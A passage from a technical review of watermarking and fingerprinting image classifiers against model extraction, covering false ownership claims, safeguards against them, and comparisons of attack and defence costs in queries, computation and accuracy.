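| Conferrable examples | 57.5% | 87.0% | 94.3% |

The innocent suspect exceeded the average threshold for every scheme and the strict threshold for every scheme except DAWN. Liu and colleagues overlook the DAWN exception in their summary and name a different scheme as the only exception. Even an accuser's model with only 75.0% accuracy was enough to pass the average thresholds against a suspect with 86.3% accuracy.

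These thresholds are also too high for an owner worried about extraction to use. Liu and colleagues made their known copies by fine-tuning the accuser's model, so the copies kept its weights. A judge who wants to recognise copies trained from random weights would have to accept lower match rates, which would make false claims easier.

They also accused a commercial service, Amazon's Rekognition, using a model trained on public photographs of celebrities. Rekognition matched about 68% of the triggers, which is above the strict threshold for every trigger-based scheme they tested. The task had only two possible answers, so 68% is less striking than it would be with ten, but they reached it without access to the service's weights or training data.

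With frontier stitching, an accuser could make a false claim without adversarial examples, because any good classifier would match the correct labels of ordinary pictures. Fingerprints are also open to false claims. In the experiments in *FIT-Print* (2025), false claims made independent models look about as close to the accuser's model as models actually derived from it.

### Safeguards and their gaps

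Dated commitments are the easiest protection to implement. They prevent an accuser from fitting triggers to a suspect model that already exists, if the judge requires a date before the suspect's release. They don't stop an accuser from using transferable examples. An accuser could also register thousands of trigger sets and later reveal only the one that fits, so the judge needs to know how many were registered. The protection also depends on adoption, and Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model with a dated commitment.

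A trusted judge can keep the triggers secret and query the suspect model without warning the person accused of copying, so neither party can easily tamper with the test. But the owner has to trust the judge with the model and the triggers. Szyller and colleagues suggest running the judge's program in protected hardware. This reduces the need to trust a person, but the test is still unfair if the triggers are badly chosen.

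That is a reason to generate the triggers by a fixed rule. An accuser could supply a cryptographic proof of having followed the rule, but Liu and colleagues point out that such a proof can't cover how the accuser picked the starting pictures, so someone could start with adversarial pictures and carry out every later step honestly. DAWN's rule for choosing labels is also vulnerable, because it depends on a coarse description of the picture, and more than 88% of the pictures Liu and colleagues altered kept the same description as the original.

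The judge could choose the triggers instead. For a watermark, the judge would have to choose them before the owner finishes training, so every owner would need the judge's help with every model, even though few models ever lead to a dispute. This wouldn't work for DAWN, whose triggers come from customers. Customers could sign their queries so that nobody can change them later, but an accuser could still get a cooperative customer to send adversarial pictures.

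The most direct way to address the problem is for the judge to train several independent models and reject any trigger set that would identify all of them as copies. This should expose triggers that match nearly every model. The test fails if the accuser had access to the suspect model before registering the triggers, because they can then search for inputs that the suspect model misclassifies but other models don't. An accuser who submits repeated claims might also learn enough about the judge's models to pass the test, so Liu and colleagues recommend limiting the number of claims or charging for them.

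An innocent developer can reduce the risk through adversarial training. In Liu and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, this lowered the match rate from 94.3% to 32.5%, and the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%. But 32.5% is still above the average threshold for abstract images, and an accuser could make larger changes to the pictures. A judge may notice larger changes more easily, unless the scheme's genuine triggers look just as odd.

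## What attack and defence cost in data and computation

Extraction mainly saves the copier the expense of labelling data. The copier still has to find or generate inputs, pay for the model's answers and train a network. The value of copying therefore depends on what labels cost and which pictures the copier already has.

### What the copier pays

Shafieinejad and colleagues copied a CIFAR-100 network with 0.46 million weights using 50,000 queries that returned only hard labels. The designers of an earlier watermark had expected extraction to take about 100 queries per weight, based on work with a two-layer network. At that rate, copying this network would have taken 46 million queries, about a thousand times as many as the attack used.

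Other tests used fewer queries. Xiao and colleagues allowed 25,000 against CIFAR-10 models and 5,000 against Imagenette models. When Xu and colleagues raised the limit from 5,000 to 50,000 queries on CIFAR-10, the copies became only slightly more accurate and kept about the same share of the mark. Limiting queries per customer may therefore give an owner little protection.

A copier without suitable pictures needs far more queries. Mei and colleagues used 20 million synthetic queries, 400 times as many as they used with real pictures. Their CIFAR-10 copies reached 85.3% accuracy, nearly as good as copies made with real pictures, but their CIFAR-100 copies were poor.

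Extraction doesn't necessarily save computing time either. Shafieinejad and colleagues timed the training of the marked model, the extraction of a copy, and a separate attack by a thief who holds the weights:

| Task and trigger type | Training the marked model | Extracting a copy | Removing the mark from stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, logo | 166 min | 244 min | 20 min |
| CIFAR-10, noise | 178 min | 208 min | 20 min |
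| CIFAR-10, abstract images | 112 min | 158 min | 33 min |
| CIFAR-100, abstract images | 203 min | 177 min | 10 min |

Extraction took 0.9 to 1.5 times as long as the owner's training, except on MNIST, where everything took a few minutes and the ratio reached 1.9.

A thief who has the weights first trains the model with a penalty on large weights, which removes the mark but lowers accuracy. They then restore the accuracy by fine-tuning on the marked model's answers. Shafieinejad and colleagues describe this as up to 17 times faster than their own extraction attack (last row of the table). On CIFAR-10, it was 5 to 12 times faster.

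### Does extraction pay?

Shafieinejad and colleagues conclude that someone who receives a marked model can remove the mark with much less effort than training a new model. Their timings for extraction support this only if effort includes preparing the data. They accept that extraction is computationally inefficient, but argue that preparing data can take as much effort as training, or more. As evidence, they cite a 2016 survey in which data scientists said they spent about 80% of their time preparing and managing data. The company behind the survey sold data-preparation services, so the figure may be too high. It also covers much more than labelling.

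Li, Wenger and colleagues (2019) reach the opposite conclusion in *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*. They divide a model's value into data collection, labelling and training computation. In their view, extraction saves only the labelling, and the copier probably pays the owner for those labels through an ordinary licence.

They tested this on a classifier for 43 kinds of German traffic sign. It was 96.1% accurate, and the owner had trained it on about 39,000 pictures. The copier had no large collection of traffic signs and used other pictures as queries:

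| Query pictures | Copy's accuracy, 50,000 pictures | Copy's accuracy, 100,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 92.8% | 94.0% |
| Faces from YouTube videos | 73.2% | 78.7% |
| Random images | 7.6% | 8.0% |

A copy trained on 100,000 ImageNet images, about two and a half times as many as the owner used, was still two percentage points less accurate than the original. Another extraction method needed nearly 13 times as many images as the owner had used to match the original's accuracy.

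Li, Wenger and colleagues then timed a copier who starts with 5,000 of the owner's training images and generates further queries from them. Reaching 95% accuracy took 9.5 times as long as training a model from scratch on labelled data. The training step was faster than training from scratch, but the paper's wording leaves unclear whether it took 12.8% of the time or 12.8% less time. Either way, generating the queries took more than 90% of the total.

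The two papers therefore disagree mainly because they assume different copiers. Shafieinejad and colleagues' copier already has plenty of unlabelled pictures from the task, so there is no need to generate queries, and getting labels from the watermarked model avoids a lot of work. Li, Wenger and colleagues' copier lacks such pictures and needs computing time to generate them. The factor of 9.5 also applies only to one way of generating queries, and not to a copier who sends public photographs, as in Knockoff Nets.

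Suppose a human label costs 2 cents and a query to the owner's model costs 0.1 cents. A copier who already has 50,000 pictures would pay $1,000 to have people label them, but only $50 to label them by extraction, which means sending them to the model. A copier who has no pictures and needs 20 million synthetic queries would pay $20,000, and could spend less by collecting pictures and hiring people to label them. If each label needed a doctor and cost $5, the 50,000 labels would cost $250,000, and even the synthetic queries would be cheaper.

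Training can take much more computation than it did in these experiments. Li, Wenger and colleagues mention an ImageNet model whose robust training took 128 graphics processors 52 hours, or about 6,700 processor-hours. A copier who wants a network of that size still has to train one, so extraction saves the most, relative to the total, where labels are expensive and training takes little computation.

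### What the owner pays

The owner's data use, computation and accuracy losses are harder to compare, because papers don't all report the same measures. The table below gives accuracy losses in percentage points, on CIFAR-10 unless another task is named. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Scheme | Trigger data | Extra models | Extra training and memory | Accuracy lost | Queries for verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
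| EWE | Patched pictures | An unmarked model, if the owner adjusts the triggers | Regular trigger batches | 0.9–1.6 | Just under 100 at 18.7% retention |
| Margin-based | 100 photographs | None | Five gradient steps to alter each trigger | 5–20 | 100 triggers |
| MEA-Defender | Combined task pictures | None | Three losses with changing weights | 7.6 | 24,156 in a hard case |
| Conferrable examples | Altered task pictures | Several copies and several independent models | One training run per extra model | 0 | – |
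| SSW | Altered task pictures | A simulated copy and at least one independent model | Repeated updates of triggers and models | 0.5–1.0 | – |
| T2S | 500 altered task pictures | An unmarked model, which becomes the simulated copy | 3 epochs: 21 min with 4.9 GB, or 7 min with 17.6 GB | 0.5 | Up to 500 triggers |
| Hard pictures from diffusion | Generated pictures | A diffusion model | Extra gradient calculations on all training data | 0.3 on Imagenette | Triggers and as many controls |
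| Class-feature watermark | Outside pictures, 0.2–0.3% of the training set | None required | Fine-tuning with two added losses | 0.3 | 150 triggers |
| TwinMark | None | None | Added losses throughout training | 1.3 on CIFAR-100 | 100 detected 9 of 10 copies |
| Neural Honeytrace | Stored combinations of task pictures | None | None | – | 590 in a hard case |

T2S has the most detailed timings. Mei and colleagues ran it on an RTX 3090, a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. One epoch of rehearsal for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 took 425 seconds and 4.9 GB with batches of 100 pictures, and 137 seconds and 17.6 GB with batches of 1,000. If memory rises linearly with batch size, about 3.5 GB is fixed and every 100 pictures add 1.4 GB.

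The faster setting, with batches of 1,000, may not give the same result. It makes 50 updates per epoch, compared with 500 for batches of 100, and Mei and colleagues' main retention results come from the smaller batches. They also don't report how long it takes to train the two models that T2S needs beforehand, each for 40 epochs. The owner would have trained one of these anyway, so this preparation adds one training run.

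Xiao and colleagues report that class-feature watermarks add computation for the loss that keeps triggers together. This computation grows with B²DK, where B is the number of triggers in a batch, D the number of features and K the number of classes, so doubling the trigger batch quadruples it. They call the overhead negligible because trigger batches are small. The owner also has to find suitable outside pictures, but only 150 were needed for CIFAR-10.

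Generating hard pictures with a diffusion model can take much longer. Zhu and colleagues note that an earlier method needed thousands of iterations to adjust the starting noise, while theirs needs only a few. Each iteration runs the whole denoising process. As an illustration, generating 200 pictures, half of them controls, with five iterations per picture and 50 denoising steps per iteration would take 50,000 runs of the diffusion network, while 2,000 iterations per picture would take 20 million. The owner also has to generate extra candidates because some will be unsuitable.

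Zhu and colleagues' training method also roughly doubles the computation of ordinary training, because finding weights that keep working after small changes takes a second gradient calculation at each step. If no existing diffusion model covers the owner's task, the owner would have to train one first, which might take more computation than training the classifier.

Neural Honeytrace avoids training, but the service needs extra computation to compare each query with the stored triggers. Because the comparison averages squared distances, the owner can calculate the triggers' average features and average squared length once and reuse them. The extra computation per query then doesn't depend on the number of triggers.

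For comparison, Li, Wenger and colleagues embedded a mark designed for stolen weights, and their models reached at least 95% of normal accuracy within 115% of normal training time. Reading the mark took less than five seconds. The owner has to embed the mark during initial training and retrain from scratch to change it.

### Lost accuracy

The owner trains each model once, but lower accuracy affects customers for as long as the model is in use. Over a million queries, a drop in accuracy of 0.5 percentage points adds 5,000 wrong answers, and a drop of 7.6 points adds 76,000.

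Xiao and colleagues measured the 7.6-point loss for MEA-Defender, whose model fell from 93.6% to 85.9%. Their text gives the loss as more than 10%, which doesn't match these figures. They also measured a loss of 1.6 points for EWE, none for blended pictures and 19.8 points for margin-based marks. The loss for margin-based marks was only about five points in their inventors' own tests.

Zhu and colleagues found similar differences on Imagenette, where an unmarked model was 98.3% accurate. EWE lowered this to 95.9%, margin-based marks to 89.8% and MEA-Defender to 87.9%, while their own method lowered it only to 98.0%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 59.1% with MEA-Defender and 79.6% with their method. Some marks can therefore reduce accuracy far more on tasks with many classes.

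Neural Honeytrace also affects accuracy, even though it doesn't change the model's weights. On the 200 bird species, Xu and colleagues measured 80.1% accuracy for the protected model and 82.4% to 82.7% for models with three other watermarks. On CIFAR-10, Neural Honeytrace had the highest accuracy of the schemes they compared.

When Karim and colleagues lengthened TwinMark's message from 32 to 1,024 bits on CIFAR-100, the marked model's accuracy fell only slightly, from 61.6% to 60.8%. Longer messages could help an owner tell many versions apart, but each new message requires another marked model.

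### Queries needed for proof

Xu and colleagues estimate that Neural Honeytrace needs 590 verification queries on the bird species, compared with 24,156 for MEA-Defender and 150,978 for EWE. These figures come from the attack that left the least of each mark: 25.6%, 4.0% and 1.6%. They calculate the number of queries with

N = 2(z₁ + z₂)² / d²

Here z₁ = 3.89 corresponds to one false alarm in 10,000, z₂ = 2.33 to a 1% chance of missing a copy, and d is the retention rate. A rate of 10% gives 7,730 queries, as Xu and colleagues report. But 25.6% gives about 1,180 and 4.0% gives about 48,300, both twice the published figures, apparently because their comparison leaves out the formula's leading factor of 2. This doesn't change the ratio between the schemes, about 41 to 1.

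The formula is a larger problem. Its d is normally the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations, but Xu and colleagues use the retention rate instead. This greatly overstates the number of queries needed when independent models rarely match. If matches are independent and the base rate is 0.5%, as chance would predict for 200 classes, a binomial test with the same error rates would need about 36 queries at 25.6% retention and roughly 500 at 4.0%. Neural Honeytrace still needs fewer queries, but both numbers are practical. However, its triggers share a target class, so the owner would still have to check how often real independent models pass.

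For TwinMark, Karim and colleagues needed only 100 ordinary test pictures to detect nine of ten copies trained on probabilities, at a false-alarm level of one in 1,000.

### A budget for one classifier

Suppose an owner wants to protect a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 with T2S. An ordinary epoch takes 20 seconds, an assumed figure, so a training run of 40 epochs takes 13 minutes. The owner extracts ten practice copies with different queries, labels and architectures, and trains 20 independent models to measure the base rate. Each of these also takes one run. The costs beyond training the marked model are:

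| Item | Amount | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked model for the triggers and the simulated copy | 1 run | 13 min |
| Rehearsal with batches of 100 | 3 epochs | 21 min |
| Practice copies | 10 runs | 2 h 13 min |
| Independent models | 20 runs | 4 h 27 min |
| Total | | About 7.2 h |

Embedding the mark takes only 8% of the owner's seven hours, and testing takes the rest. A scheme that needs no training would therefore save about half an hour. The model also loses about 0.5 percentage points of accuracy, and the owner needs 500 altered pictures from the existing training set.

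Even if none of the 20 independent models passes the ownership test, the true pass rate could still be as high as 14%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would require 299 models with no passes, which would take almost three days of computing on the same card.

Under the same assumptions, the copier needs 50,000 pictures, 50,000 answers and one training run of 13 minutes. The owner uses about 30 times as much computing time as the copier, mostly to make the evidence reliable. This is still little time for a small classifier, but if a model takes a week to train, 31 extra runs would take more than seven months on the same equipment, and the owner would have to use fewer or smaller test models.

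### What makes the bill grow

Almost every step takes more computation with a larger model, because each practice copy and independent model takes longer to train. T2S also needs more memory for its second derivatives. Mei and colleagues consider it best suited to models of moderate size, such as those that run on small devices. For larger models, they suggest splitting the work across several graphics cards, recalculating some intermediate results instead of storing them, or rehearsing on a small part of the data.

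More classes can lower accuracy, as with MEA-Defender, and they increase the number of possible source and target pairs. CIFAR-10 has 90 such pairs, while CIFAR-100 has 9,900, too many for an owner to try them all. TwinMark's score mark needs labelled test pictures from every class. But more classes usually make chance matches rarer, so proof needs fewer queries.

Only some of the work has to be repeated for each released version. The independent models can be reused if the task and its data stay the same, but each version needs its own unmarked model, rehearsal and practice copies. In the example above, every further version would add about 2.8 hours, and ten versions would take about 32 hours in total. With Neural Honeytrace, the owner can change the mark without training, but still needs new practice copies to find out whether the new mark transfers.

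### A copier who pays for everything

A copier can also collect pictures, have people label them, and train a network from random weights. That network is independent of the watermarked model, so no watermark can identify it. A watermark can at most remove the advantage of stealing a model over building one.

Many copiers might buy correct labels for part of their data and use the marked model to label the rest, which weakens some marks at a fraction of the full labelling cost. Testing whether a mark survives in copies trained with different shares of correct labels would show an owner how much a copier has to spend to remove it.

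Głuch, Turan and colleagues (2024) study a related limit in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*. They consider classification tasks that some training method can learn with low error within a time T. The owner gives a thief the model and a set of test questions. In their definition, a watermark has four properties:

- The owner's model is accurate on ordinary inputs.
- Someone who spends time T training a model from scratch can answer the questions well.
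- A thief with much less time gets many of them wrong, even with the owner's model.
- The thief can't tell the questions from ordinary inputs.

Here, a suspect's mistakes on the questions are the evidence of theft, as they would be if the questions were adversarial examples for the stolen model. An adversarial defence answers such questions correctly or recognises them as an attack, without rejecting ordinary inputs. A transferable attack generates questions that look ordinary but fool every defender that has comparable computing time.

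By the theorem, every such task allows at least one of a watermark, an adversarial defence or a transferable attack. Roughly, which one depends on how long it takes to withstand the hardest ordinary-looking questions. If a fast defender can do it, there is a defence. If it takes about as long as training from scratch, the questions can serve as a watermark. If even that much time is not enough, the questions are a transferable attack. Głuch and colleagues construct a task with a transferable attack, using encryption that allows calculations on encrypted data, so the third case can't be left out.

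The theorem's assumptions limit what it implies for extraction. Both sides can draw correctly labelled examples, so the theorem covers the computation they need but not the effort of obtaining labels. It gives no guarantee against a thief who has time to train from scratch, and Shafieinejad and colleagues' copiers took about that long. It also shows only that one of the three exists for a task, not how an owner could find out which one or build a watermark for a particular image classifier.
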